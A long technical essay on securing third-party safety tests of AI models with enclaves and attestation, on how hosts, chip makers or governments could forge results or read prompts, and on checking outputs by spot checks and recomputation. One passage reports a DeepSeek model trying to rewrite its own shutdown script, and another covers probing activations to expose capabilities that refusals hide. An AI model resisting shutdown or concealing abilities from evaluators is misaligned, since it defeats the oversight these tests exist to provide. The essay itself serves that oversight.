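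The test was double-blind, but Singapore took more risk than Google. Google's weights stayed in its own cloud, so it had to trust almost no one new. Singapore sent its prompts to a machine for which Google, the company under test, supplied nearly everything except the chips. The 2024 trial divided control better, although nothing was at stake. Anthropic played the developer, Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

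The pilot still gave Singapore much more than a promise that Google would not log its prompts. Because the prompts were encrypted in an enclave, there should be no readable log that an engineer could accidentally copy into a training set. Google could probably have defeated the protection deliberately, but that would have taken effort and been very embarrassing if it came out. An institute could reasonably accept this if it were worried about carelessness, but not if it were worried about a government order, because the same government has authority over Google, Intel and NVIDIA.

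### Certifying code that outsiders can't read

A measurement identifies hidden code but doesn't describe what the code does. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026), of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that an enclave inspect the code and issue a signed certificate of what it found. This is a form of property-based attestation, which certifies a property of a program, such as having no way to send data out, rather than only its identity. Researchers have discussed the idea since 2004, but in earlier versions somebody outside the company that owned the code had to see it.

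Suppose the developer's secret inference code has the three-digit hash 305. The institute would learn about it in three stages:

1. A public building program in one enclave compiles the code. The chip signs a certificate that source code 305 produced a file with measurement 268.
2. A public auditing program in another enclave examines the same code. The chip signs a second certificate, that source code 305 passed a particular set of checks.
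3. On the day of the test, the institute asks the host's machine for an attestation and receives 268.

The institute can now conclude that the program on the machine came from code that passed the checks. If the developer had sent a clean version to the auditing program and a different one to the building program, the two certificates would show different source hashes. Both certificates also include a hash of the build settings, so the developer can't change those between the audit and the build.

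The building and auditing programs have to be public so that the institute can work out their correct measurements. The developer's own build can be secret and need not be reproducible, which makes the scheme much more practical for a company like Google.

How much a certificate shows depends on the checks behind it. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program many random inputs to see whether it fails, and a pass shows only that nothing went wrong in that run. A formal proof is much stronger, but it depends on the stated assumptions and would be very hard to produce for a large inference program. The developer could also run many audits and reveal only the ones it passed. Imamura therefore recommends that whoever relies on the certificate specify the checks in advance.

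The scheme could also let an auditing program run a safety test on a secret model and certify the score together with a hash of the weights, for later comparison with the weights in use. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol works in much the same way.

Imamura has built only a small part of this. In the prototype, an Intel enclave checked the syntax of a Python script, scanned it with Bandit, a free security tool, and signed the result. The prototype did not connect this certificate to a compiled program, and it did not involve a graphics chip or a language model. The half of the scheme that covers building the program comes from separate work by Hugenroth and colleagues in 2025.

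### Controlled access to a model's internal activity

A double-blind test like Google's shows the tester only what the model writes. If the model refuses all the pathogen prompts, the institute can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that testers need to look inside the model to find suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer thought it had removed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

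The most useful evidence is often in the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. A tester can record them, or change them during a run and see how the answer changes. For example, the institute might find a pattern of activations that accompanies refusals and suppress it. If the model then wrote a recipe for growing the pathogen, the institute would know that the refusals had hidden a capability.

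Developers are reluctant to let testers record activations because these can reveal the weights. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of weights. A tester who recorded the exact values of 1,000 sufficiently different inputs and their outputs could calculate the whole table by solving simultaneous equations. Layers in real models are larger and the numbers are rounded, but a tester with unlimited recordings could still learn a lot about the weights.

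*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a compromise in which the model runs in an enclave, a standard interface gives the tester selected signals about the model's internal activity but not its weights, and a controlled exit limits how much information can leave. The tester might, for instance, get the verdict of a detector that ran on the model's activations but not the activations themselves. The design has three versions, which divide trust between the parties differently so that more developers might agree to take part.

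The proposal describes the confidential hardware as ready for production, but the interface for testers still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has made some progress on this with its own design. It ran vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for recording activations, inside enclaves supplied by the company Tinfoil. The model was GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on what testers may access. However, GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer had to risk exposing secrets.

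McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing about the experiment for Tinfoil, report that confidential mode made runs with vllm-lens take 33 to 38 per cent longer. In ordinary use, it adds about 7 per cent for this model. The slowdown is greater with vllm-lens because the tool can't copy activations out while the graphics chip works through a bundle of commands. It therefore turns bundling off, and each command has to cross the encrypted link separately.

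Looking inside a model slows a test by more than the percentages show, because they compare the enclave with an equally slow run outside one. In the detailed timings, a sample task took 0.445 seconds in normal operation and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens in confidential mode, almost five times as long. Most of the difference came from turning off bundling, which would slow the test on any machine. At that rate, a ten-hour test would take about two days, which an institute with a two-week window could still manage.

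Other researchers are more cautious about how ready the technology is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems "substantial". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds solid agreement among researchers that deeper access allows better scrutiny, but also finds that the secure infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible. The cautious and optimistic views can both be right if the chips are ready but the software for managing keys, checking attestations and keeping secure logs is not. The 2026 pilot supports this reading because all three of its acknowledged gaps were in software and services.

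### Whether the proposals would have helped Singapore

Imamura's certificates could have reduced the uncertainty left by Google's unread code. Google could have submitted the code to a public auditing program, which would have checked it for ways to send out Singapore's prompts. A clean result would have helped considerably, although a scanner can miss a well-hidden leak. Certifying that the code did not alter the model's answers would be harder, because an auditor would first need an exact description of what the code should do, and that description could be difficult to write without revealing Google's design.

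The certificates would have worked best for the operating system. Google could have compiled Confidential Space in a public build program and supplied its private signing keys as secret settings. Singapore would then have had proof that the published source code produced the measured system, even though nobody else could repeat the build. The operating system would have needed its own certificate, because an application's certificate doesn't cover the operating system underneath it.

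Even with certificates, the attestation would still have relied on Google. The third stage depends on an honest report of what the machine is running on the day, and in the pilot that report came through Google's services. To avoid relying on Google, Singapore would have had to check the evidence from the chips against Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates. This requires no new invention, but it does require a cloud service that hands over the evidence and staff who can check it.

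Access to Gemini's internal activity might have shown Singapore whether the model was hiding something, but not whether Google's code was. Singapore would also have had to trust the activations, because they would have reached the tester through Google's inference software, and unread code could have altered them on the way. The controlled exit could have helped to keep the prompts from leaving if it had covered Google's code as well as the tester's, but Singapore would have needed to inspect the exit and the operating system beneath it.

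Moving the test to another company's cloud would have reduced Singapore's dependence on Google more than either proposal. Imamura recommends a neutral host for the building and auditing programs, because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to steal its signing keys. The same reasoning applies to the test itself. But the move would have required Google to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights. Some developers already keep their weights in another company's cloud, and *AI Security Priorities* mentions projects to run OpenAI's models confidentially on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic's on Amazon's. However, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so neither would be a neutral host for tests of its partner's models.

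## Who must not collude

An enclave divides control of the test between two companies. The host has the machine but cannot read the encrypted memory. The chip maker certifies the keys that sign attestations, but it does not have the machine and never receives the prompts.

The chip maker and the host could easily cheat together. The chip maker could certify a key for an ordinary computer that the host controls, and the host could use that key to sign a report with the measurements the institute expects. The institute would find the signature valid and send the key that unlocks its 1,000 prompts. It could not notice the fraud, because its check relies on the chip maker certifying only genuine chips.

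Confidential computing therefore depends on the assumption that the host and the chip maker will not act together against the user.

### The commercial argument

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because a cloud company that tampered with a server would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Like most researchers in the field, they assume without argument that the chip maker issues keys honestly and ships no back doors or malicious updates.

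The argument is convincing for ordinary customers. A cloud company that serves thousands of banks and hospitals would be foolish to risk losing them over 1,000 test prompts. The chip maker has even more to lose, since one forged certificate would cast doubt on every chip it has sold. A conspiracy would also need skilled people in both companies, and any of them might talk.

But the fear of losing customers deters only cheating that customers might discover, and a false certificate looks the same as a genuine one. The two companies may also not be free to refuse. A government with authority over both could order them to take part in the fraud and forbid them to mention it. If the fraud came out, both could tell their customers that they had no choice.

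American law gives officials broad powers to demand data but no clear power to make a company falsify anything, so Intel could fight an order to issue a false certificate. An intelligence agency could avoid the courts by stealing a signing key. But if an ally learned that the United States had used Intel's certificates to deceive it, foreign customers would have a good reason to stop buying American chips. A government would probably save the ability to forge certificates for something more valuable than one model's safety score. The risk therefore seems small when allies test commercial models, but much larger when a result could determine whether a rival is found to have broken a treaty.

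### Three arrangements for the same test

Suppose the institute and the developer have each checked the test program and agreed on it. The table shows who could still read the 1,000 prompts and who could change the reported number of harmful answers from 70 to 50.

| Arrangement | Who could read the prompts | Who could forge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, host and chip maker all under one state | That state, through the host and the chip maker; the host alone, if it can extract a chip's keys | The same parties |
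| Host under one state, chip maker under another | The two states together; the host alone, if it can extract a chip's keys | The same parties |
| Foreign chips in the institute's own building | The chip maker, if it has hidden a flaw in the chip and can get data out of the building | The chip maker, through a hidden flaw; the institute itself |

The original example uses the first arrangement, as did Singapore's test of Gemini in Google's cloud. Under this arrangement, the institute has to trust one government not to use powers it clearly has.

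A French-owned cloud with Intel and NVIDIA chips would be an example of the second. The United States could order Intel to issue a false certificate, but American agencies would still need the French company's help, or a way into its network, to use it. This is an improvement, although the United States could still stop the test by cutting off the developer.

The third arrangement is the safest for the institute and the most dangerous for the developer, because the institute has physical access to the machine. The developer would have to trust a foreign government's engineers not to extract the keys and copy the weights. The commercial argument would not apply, since a government institute has no customers to lose. Outsiders would also find the result less convincing, because if the institute announced 70 harmful answers, the developer could reply that the institute had forged the attestation.

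### Physical access and the chip makers' position

Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted signing keys from current chips and forged attestations. A host that can do this does not need the chip maker's help, so having the host and the chip maker in different countries no longer protects the test.

The chip makers do not promise to prevent such physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the research, that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Both companies design enclaves mainly to protect against a cloud's software and administrators, and they rely on the cloud's physical security to stop everyone else. That is reasonable for a bank that broadly trusts its cloud company, but a foreign government has most reason to fear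 an attacker who controls physical access to the machines.

A chip maker may still fix a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different weakness that also required physical access. AMD was not obliged to provide these updates, and an institute could not have counted on them.

A host state is the party best placed to get physical access. Unlike a criminal, who has to get past the guards, it can order the company to let its engineers in and give them months to work. The engineers may not even need the machine that the institute rented, because an ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. The state could prepare a server in its own laboratory and have the company connect the institute to that one.

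The data centre's location therefore matters more for tampering than for legal orders. An American warrant can reach an American company's server in any country, but someone tampering with it has to be in the same room. If the server is in the institute's own capital, foreign agents would have to work in secret, and local police could guard the building. This helps only if the institute can confirm that its test is running there.

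### Proving which data centre a machine is in

Rezabek and colleagues propose a method for this, called data-centre execution assurance. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a separate security chip that many servers already contain. The cloud company certifies the TPM, much as the chip maker certifies the processor, and the TPM records hashes of the software that runs beneath the enclave. The institute then makes four checks:

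1. It sends a fresh random number and receives two signed reports, one from the enclave and one from the TPM.
2. It checks that the enclave's report contains a hash of the key that signed the TPM's report. The host therefore can't substitute a report from another machine's TPM.
3. It compares the measurements in the two reports, which should match where they cover the same software.
4. It follows the TPM's certificates up to the cloud company.

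In the weaker version, the cloud company runs a software imitation of a TPM, so the institute depends on the company's honesty. In the stronger version, the customer rents a whole server, and its physical TPM lets the signing key work only if the approved software has started. Rezabek and colleagues built the stronger version on Google's cloud with Intel processors. Producing a TPM report takes about half a second, a delay that would not matter to the institute.

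Google also offers a simpler check. According to Flashbots, a company that employs several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers, anyone can look up an Intel processor's unique number in a public registry to see whether it belongs to Google's cloud.

Both methods would expose a small operator that pretended to run its servers in Google's data centre. Neither protects the institute from Google or the US government, because both rely on the cloud company to guard its machines and issue accurate certificates. If the data centre is in the United States, the proof shows that the server is in a building American officials can enter. The proof is much more useful for a data centre in the institute's own capital, provided that the certificates identify the site and nobody has forced the company to issue false ones.

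### Endorsements from several organisations

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a cheaper method that any organisation can use. The organisation reads the unique number of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. A remote user carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the processor's number appears on one of those certificates. The extra check adds only a few milliseconds. If someone compromises a machine, the organisation can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

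Chip makers have similar schemes. AMD gives signing keys to cloud companies that register with it, and Intel lets a machine's owner vouch for the machine. Each scheme covers only its own company's chips, while Sakurai's covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

A certificate from the host would not reassure an institute that distrusts the host, but the institute could send its own inspectors to watch the server's installation and sign a certificate themselves. Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. To register a machine, members may see it in person or attach radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority must approve each new entry. If the members came from several countries, no single government could order a majority to lie.

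Sakurai considers this process costly. That is a fair complaint for a company with thousands of servers, but a government that needs one rack for an important test could easily afford it. However, a witness can confirm only where the machine was on the day of the visit, and what happens to it afterwards depends on whoever guards it.

The institute could also repeat its test on chips from two makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, so that a forger would need keys from both. This would help if one company's design had a flaw, but it would do little against the US government, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Arm is based in Britain, but Sakurai had to test Arm's confidential-computing design on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

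### Neutral hosts, seals and better chips

Imamura, who recommends a neutral host, considers large cloud companies natural candidates. Their data centres are tightly controlled, and even the locations are often secret. This should keep out a dishonest developer, but a government can ask the company where the machine is. So the institute would need a neutral company in a neutral country. It would still have to assume that the host stays neutral under pressure and that the chip maker does not help either side.

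Guards and seals could make a less neutral site acceptable. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could vouch for servers on a customer's own premises if the servers were kept in tamper-evident enclosures that record intrusions. In the example, the developer could seal a cabinet in the institute's building, install a camera and inspect both after the test. These safeguards might persuade the developer to send its weights.

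The two sides would have to assume that the machine was not already compromised when they sealed it and that nobody can open and reseal the cabinet unnoticed. Seals also protect integrity better than they protect secrecy. If the institute finds a broken seal, it can discard the result and repeat the test, but if someone has copied the institute's prompts or the developer's weights, neither can be made secret again.

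Chip makers could also redesign their memory protection. According to a technical paper from Intel (2026), the company's current designs partly protect the secrecy of data against physical attacks, but they don't protect against an attacker who puts old data back into memory. A stronger mode partly protects against altered data, but it uses memory space that would otherwise help correct errors, which makes the machine less reliable.

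An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted the recent attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026. Even if a better chip appeared next year, many data centres would keep their existing ones for years. A better chip would protect the institute only from the host, and the institute would still have to trust the company that made the chip.

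### The chip maker's own powers

A chip maker keeps some control over its chips after selling them, much of it through firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's security functions. Outsiders can't read much of this firmware, and the chip accepts only versions the maker has signed.

The institute takes a risk whether it refuses or accepts an update. If it refuses, its machine may have a known flaw, and the developer's software may reject the machine as out of date. If it accepts, the part of the chip on which everything else depends will run new code that the institute can't fully inspect. It should normally accept, because known flaws are a more likely danger than a malicious update. But it could avoid updating just before an important test, and wait to see whether researchers find problems in the new version.

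The maker can also revoke certificates, which is necessary because users have to stop trusting a chip whose keys have leaked. But revocation can also affect finished tests. Imamura explains that when a chip maker revokes a flawed firmware version, any audit certificate issued under that version stops passing verification, and someone has to run the audit again on an updated machine. Suppose the institute published its 70 harmful answers in March and the chip maker revoked the firmware in June. To get a new certificate, the institute would need the model again, and the developer might decline. The institute should keep a dated copy of the original evidence, with the revocation lists in force at the time. This would show that the certificate was valid in March, but not that nobody had exploited the flaw by then.

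Finally, a user needs current information from the chip maker to check an attestation. Intel runs online services that register new servers and supply certificates, revocation lists and details of which firmware versions are secure. Some systems also use an Intel service to approve each machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from Manifold Labs and Intel, describes a network of this kind. Each virtual machine starts with an encrypted disk and receives the key only after Intel's service approves its attestation. The network then repeats the check about every 72 minutes, and a machine that fails gets no new work.

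If the institute used this design in its own building and Intel stopped answering, the institute could not start a new machine. A machine already running would fail its next check, perhaps an hour into a ten-hour test. The host state could cause this without entering the building or sending an order to anyone in the institute's country.

Sanctions have interrupted software services, though apparently not an attestation service so far. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

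An institute can reduce this risk by downloading Intel's certificates and lists in advance and checking attestations on its own computers. It could then finish a test during a dispute, though the downloaded data would go out of date and it might not be able to register new servers. Relying on a cloud company's attestation service would only add another foreign supplier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, calls Microsoft's service "a proprietary black box" because users must trust its signature instead of checking the hardware's evidence themselves.

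### China's questions about NVIDIA's chips

China has publicly accused NVIDIA of the kind of hidden control that worries testers. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chip maker to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

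NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches either, and should not have them, because hackers could find and use any such mechanism. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to decrypt messages and turned out to have security flaws.

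China published no technical evidence of a back door in the H20, and it had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the chip, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. NVIDIA's denial is plausible, because a discovered back door would be disastrous for its business. But outsiders can't confirm the denial while much of the chip's design and firmware is secret. An institute that runs its tests on NVIDIA chips has to rely on that denial too.

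### American proposals for location checks

The main proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The bill would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking where exported AI chips are or for keeping count of them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the text, would have accepted methods including on-site audits, regular certifications from American companies that control the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

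In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. The check may be accurate enough to show that a chip is not where its owner claims, but the institute could not use it to tell whether a server was in a guarded data centre or in a laboratory across the street.

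In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account.

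The bill is now close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress still has to pass the defence bill. NVIDIA has already begun to act on its own, announcing on 30 November that smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

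To satisfy a location check, an institute that bought NVIDIA chips to avoid foreign control might have to run tracking software or admit auditors to the room where it keeps its test prompts. The check itself would not let anyone read the prompts or turn off the institute's machines, but the institute should insist that any tracking software run outside the enclave and that its own staff accompany the auditors.

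## Checking the result without trusting the machine

An institute that does not want to rely on a chip maker's keys can check the answers instead of the machine. The strongest check is to run the model on machines that neither the developer nor its government controls. This requires a copy of the weights, so it works best for models that anyone can download.

### Running open models independently

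The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with public weights on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it avoided Z.ai's interface and those of other companies that host the model, because tests through them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The British institute also avoided the developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro for UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

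This arrangement solves most of the problems in the running example. Z.ai could not read CAISI's prompts, connect CAISI to a more cautious model or end the test. CAISI did not need anyone's permission to publish, and it reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building attacks on software.

Other testers can examine the same file. CAISI published an assessment of the next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests twelve days later. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might have a reason to exaggerate the model's dangers, but anyone who doubts its results can repeat the tests.

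But the tester has to get the settings right. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check that it had set up the model correctly. Scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

The developer's hosted service may also behave differently from the bare weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. A government needs the unfiltered figure to judge the risk from criminals who download the model, and the filtered figure to judge the risk from the public website.

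Timing is another difficulty, because evaluators may have to test a model before its weights are public. The British and American institutes did so with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. Moonshot later released the weights, and outsiders can now run the model on their own machines, as TechInformed notes. Z.ai also said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

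Some future Chinese models may never be available this way. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model online no longer implies approval to release its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

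The option does not exist for closed models. Even CAISI, a US government body, tested the models of two US companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, through cloud interfaces.

### Spot checks

If a closed model has to run on the host's machine, the institute can have a sample of the answers recomputed somewhere else:

1. The host runs all 1,000 prompts and sends the institute a signed hash of the complete file of answers. This is a commitment, because the host can no longer change an answer without changing the hash.
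2. The institute chooses some of the answers at random.
3. A second machine, outside the host's control, runs the same prompts with the same weights and settings, and the institute compares the results.

The host must commit before the institute chooses. Otherwise it could answer the chosen prompts honestly and falsify the rest.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the answers is false. A single random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false answer is therefore:

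1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The host has to change 20 of the 1,000 answers, or 2 per cent, to reduce the harmful ones from 70 to 50. If the institute checks 150 answers, its chance of catching at least one change is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. The true figure is closer to 96 per cent, because the formula allows for checking the same answer twice, which the institute would not do.

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so spot checks are very efficient for a large service. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a host that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records it kept.

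They are much less efficient when a few answers decide the outcome. If the true number of harmful answers were 51, the host could prevent the public warning by changing just one, and 150 checks would have only a 15 per cent chance of finding it. The institute doesn't know the true number, but it can work out the smallest fraud that would have mattered from the number the host reports:

| Harmful answers reported | Fewest changes that would hide a result above 50 | Chance that 150 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
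|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 97% | 132 |
| 45 | 6 | 62% | 393 |
| 50 | 1 | 15% | 950 |

The institute should therefore wait until it sees the reported result before deciding how many answers to check. It should check every answer that would matter by itself, such as the replies to its most dangerous pathogen prompts, and choose at random which of the others to check.

### The second machine

The second machine needs the weights, which the developer refuses to send. If the institute had a trusted machine with the weights, it could run the whole test there.

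Spot checks are still useful if that machine is small or available only briefly. Checking a finished answer is quicker than writing one, because the model can process all the words at once instead of producing them one by one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking is three to five times faster. Some tests are also very long. The British institute let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt to break into a simulated company network, and usually made ten attempts per model. A developer might agree to a few hours of checking on a second machine in a neutral country, but not to a month of testing there.

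*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks the host's work without moving the weights. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers. As the host runs the model, it saves the numbers that pass from each block to the next and sends their hashes to the client. Afterwards, the client picks some blocks at random. An enclave on the host's side loads only those blocks, recomputes them, and tells the client whether the results match. The enclave never has to hold the whole model, so an ordinary processor can do the checking, and the model can run at nearly full speed on unprotected graphics chips.

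AFTUNE is a practical design for a client who suspects a cloud company of quietly using a cheaper model. But Jin and colleagues leave attacks on enclaves out of scope, so AFTUNE would add little against a host state that can extract a chip's keys. The host could also read the institute's prompts, because the main run happens outside the enclave.

### Why honest machines disagree

Recomputing an answer is not a simple test, because two machines often give different answers even when nobody has tampered with either. Computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding.

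Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A language model does billions of additions for every word, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the machine is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. After that, two runs of the same prompt may have little in common.

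Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely word. An institute that demanded identical text would therefore accuse honest hosts, and a dishonest host could blame rounding differences for changes it had made.

One solution is to force the model to calculate in a fixed order. *EigenAI* (2026) does this so that a dispute can be settled by checking whether two outputs are identical. Fixed-order software used to be slower, and Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 per cent for one version, although DeepSeek says the overhead in its V4 model is minimal. *LLM-42* (2026) limits the slowdown by enforcing identical results only for tasks that need them, such as evaluations and audits.

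Cankaya's own solution is to record the conditions of each run without changing the software. In experiments on rented NVIDIA chips, repeated runs matched bit for bit if the chip type, weights, software versions, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips. It reproduced their calculations exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, so a government could check a host's work without buying the same chips. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, and most frontier models are of this type.

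If this works for larger models, the institute could detect a host that ran different software from what it declared, because that software would round differently and give slightly different numbers.

### Setting a tolerance

When the institute can't reproduce the exact conditions, it has to decide how much disagreement between results to accept. *TAO* (2025) limits the error for each mathematical operation in the model. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare the words the model produces.

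The method relies on the randomness in how models choose tokens. The model calculates a score for each possible next token, then the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers all come from one starting number, called a seed. If the host and the institute use the same seed, they should almost always choose the same token, and in the experiments they did so more than 98 per cent of the time.

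The institute runs the host's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. Wherever the copy would have chosen a different token, the institute measures how far the total for the host's token falls below the total for the copy's token. If the copy's token has a total of 5.02, rounding could easily explain a host token with 5.01, but almost certainly not one with 1.30. The institute averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than an honest host's machines would produce.

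Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured accuracy at a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. When a host secretly compressed the weights to four bits each, the method scored above 0.999 after 300 tokens, roughly one answer in the running example. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory less precisely, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

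The method worked less well on the largest model when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. It could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness, or a fault that made the software choose between the top two tokens at random 1 per cent of the time. Either using the same hardware as the host or giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this. One ordinary software package produced such large differences on this model that the researchers left it out of their main set of honest runs. The tolerance therefore depends partly on a judgment about which set-ups count as honest, and the institute and the host should agree on this before the test.

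Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high if the institute judges each answer separately. Over 150 checks of an honest host, the chance of at least one false alarm is 78 per cent. The institute would need a stricter threshold for single answers, or a second check of each suspicious one, before accusing a foreign company of fraud.

The researchers did not test the fraud in the example, in which the host replaces a harmful answer with a refusal. Their method would probably catch it, because the true model would rarely choose the opening words of a refusal where it had actually written a recipe. A second method in the same paper compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It needs only two tokens to detect four-bit compression, but it probably would not catch this fraud. A host could write the refusal itself, run it through the true model and submit the resulting record.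 The record would match perfectly, because the method checks only that the model processed the text, not who wrote it.

### Testing which model an interface serves

Sometimes the institute only wants to know whether an interface connects to the model the developer named. Honest companies get this wrong too. Karvonen and colleagues mention that some companies offering the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's use of software tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time.

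In the most general test, the institute sends the same prompts many times to the interface and to a trusted copy, then calculates whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. This test needs no seed and no access to the host's software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who call it model equality testing, reported that with about ten answers per prompt it typically detected an altered model 77 per cent of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from those produced by Meta's published weights.

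Another test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one answer from the interface and about 100 from the trusted copy, and checks whether the interface's words rank where they should among the copy's choices. Karvonen and colleagues report that this test could not reliably distinguish a model compressed to eight bits from the original. They also show how a host running a compressed model could evade a simpler test, which measures how likely the answers are on average. The host adjusts the model's randomness until the average matches, and the test then does little better than guessing.

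Fingerprints of the model's internal activity offer more detail, but the host has to supply them. One system, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. It used a single tolerance for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too loose to detect small changes such as compression.

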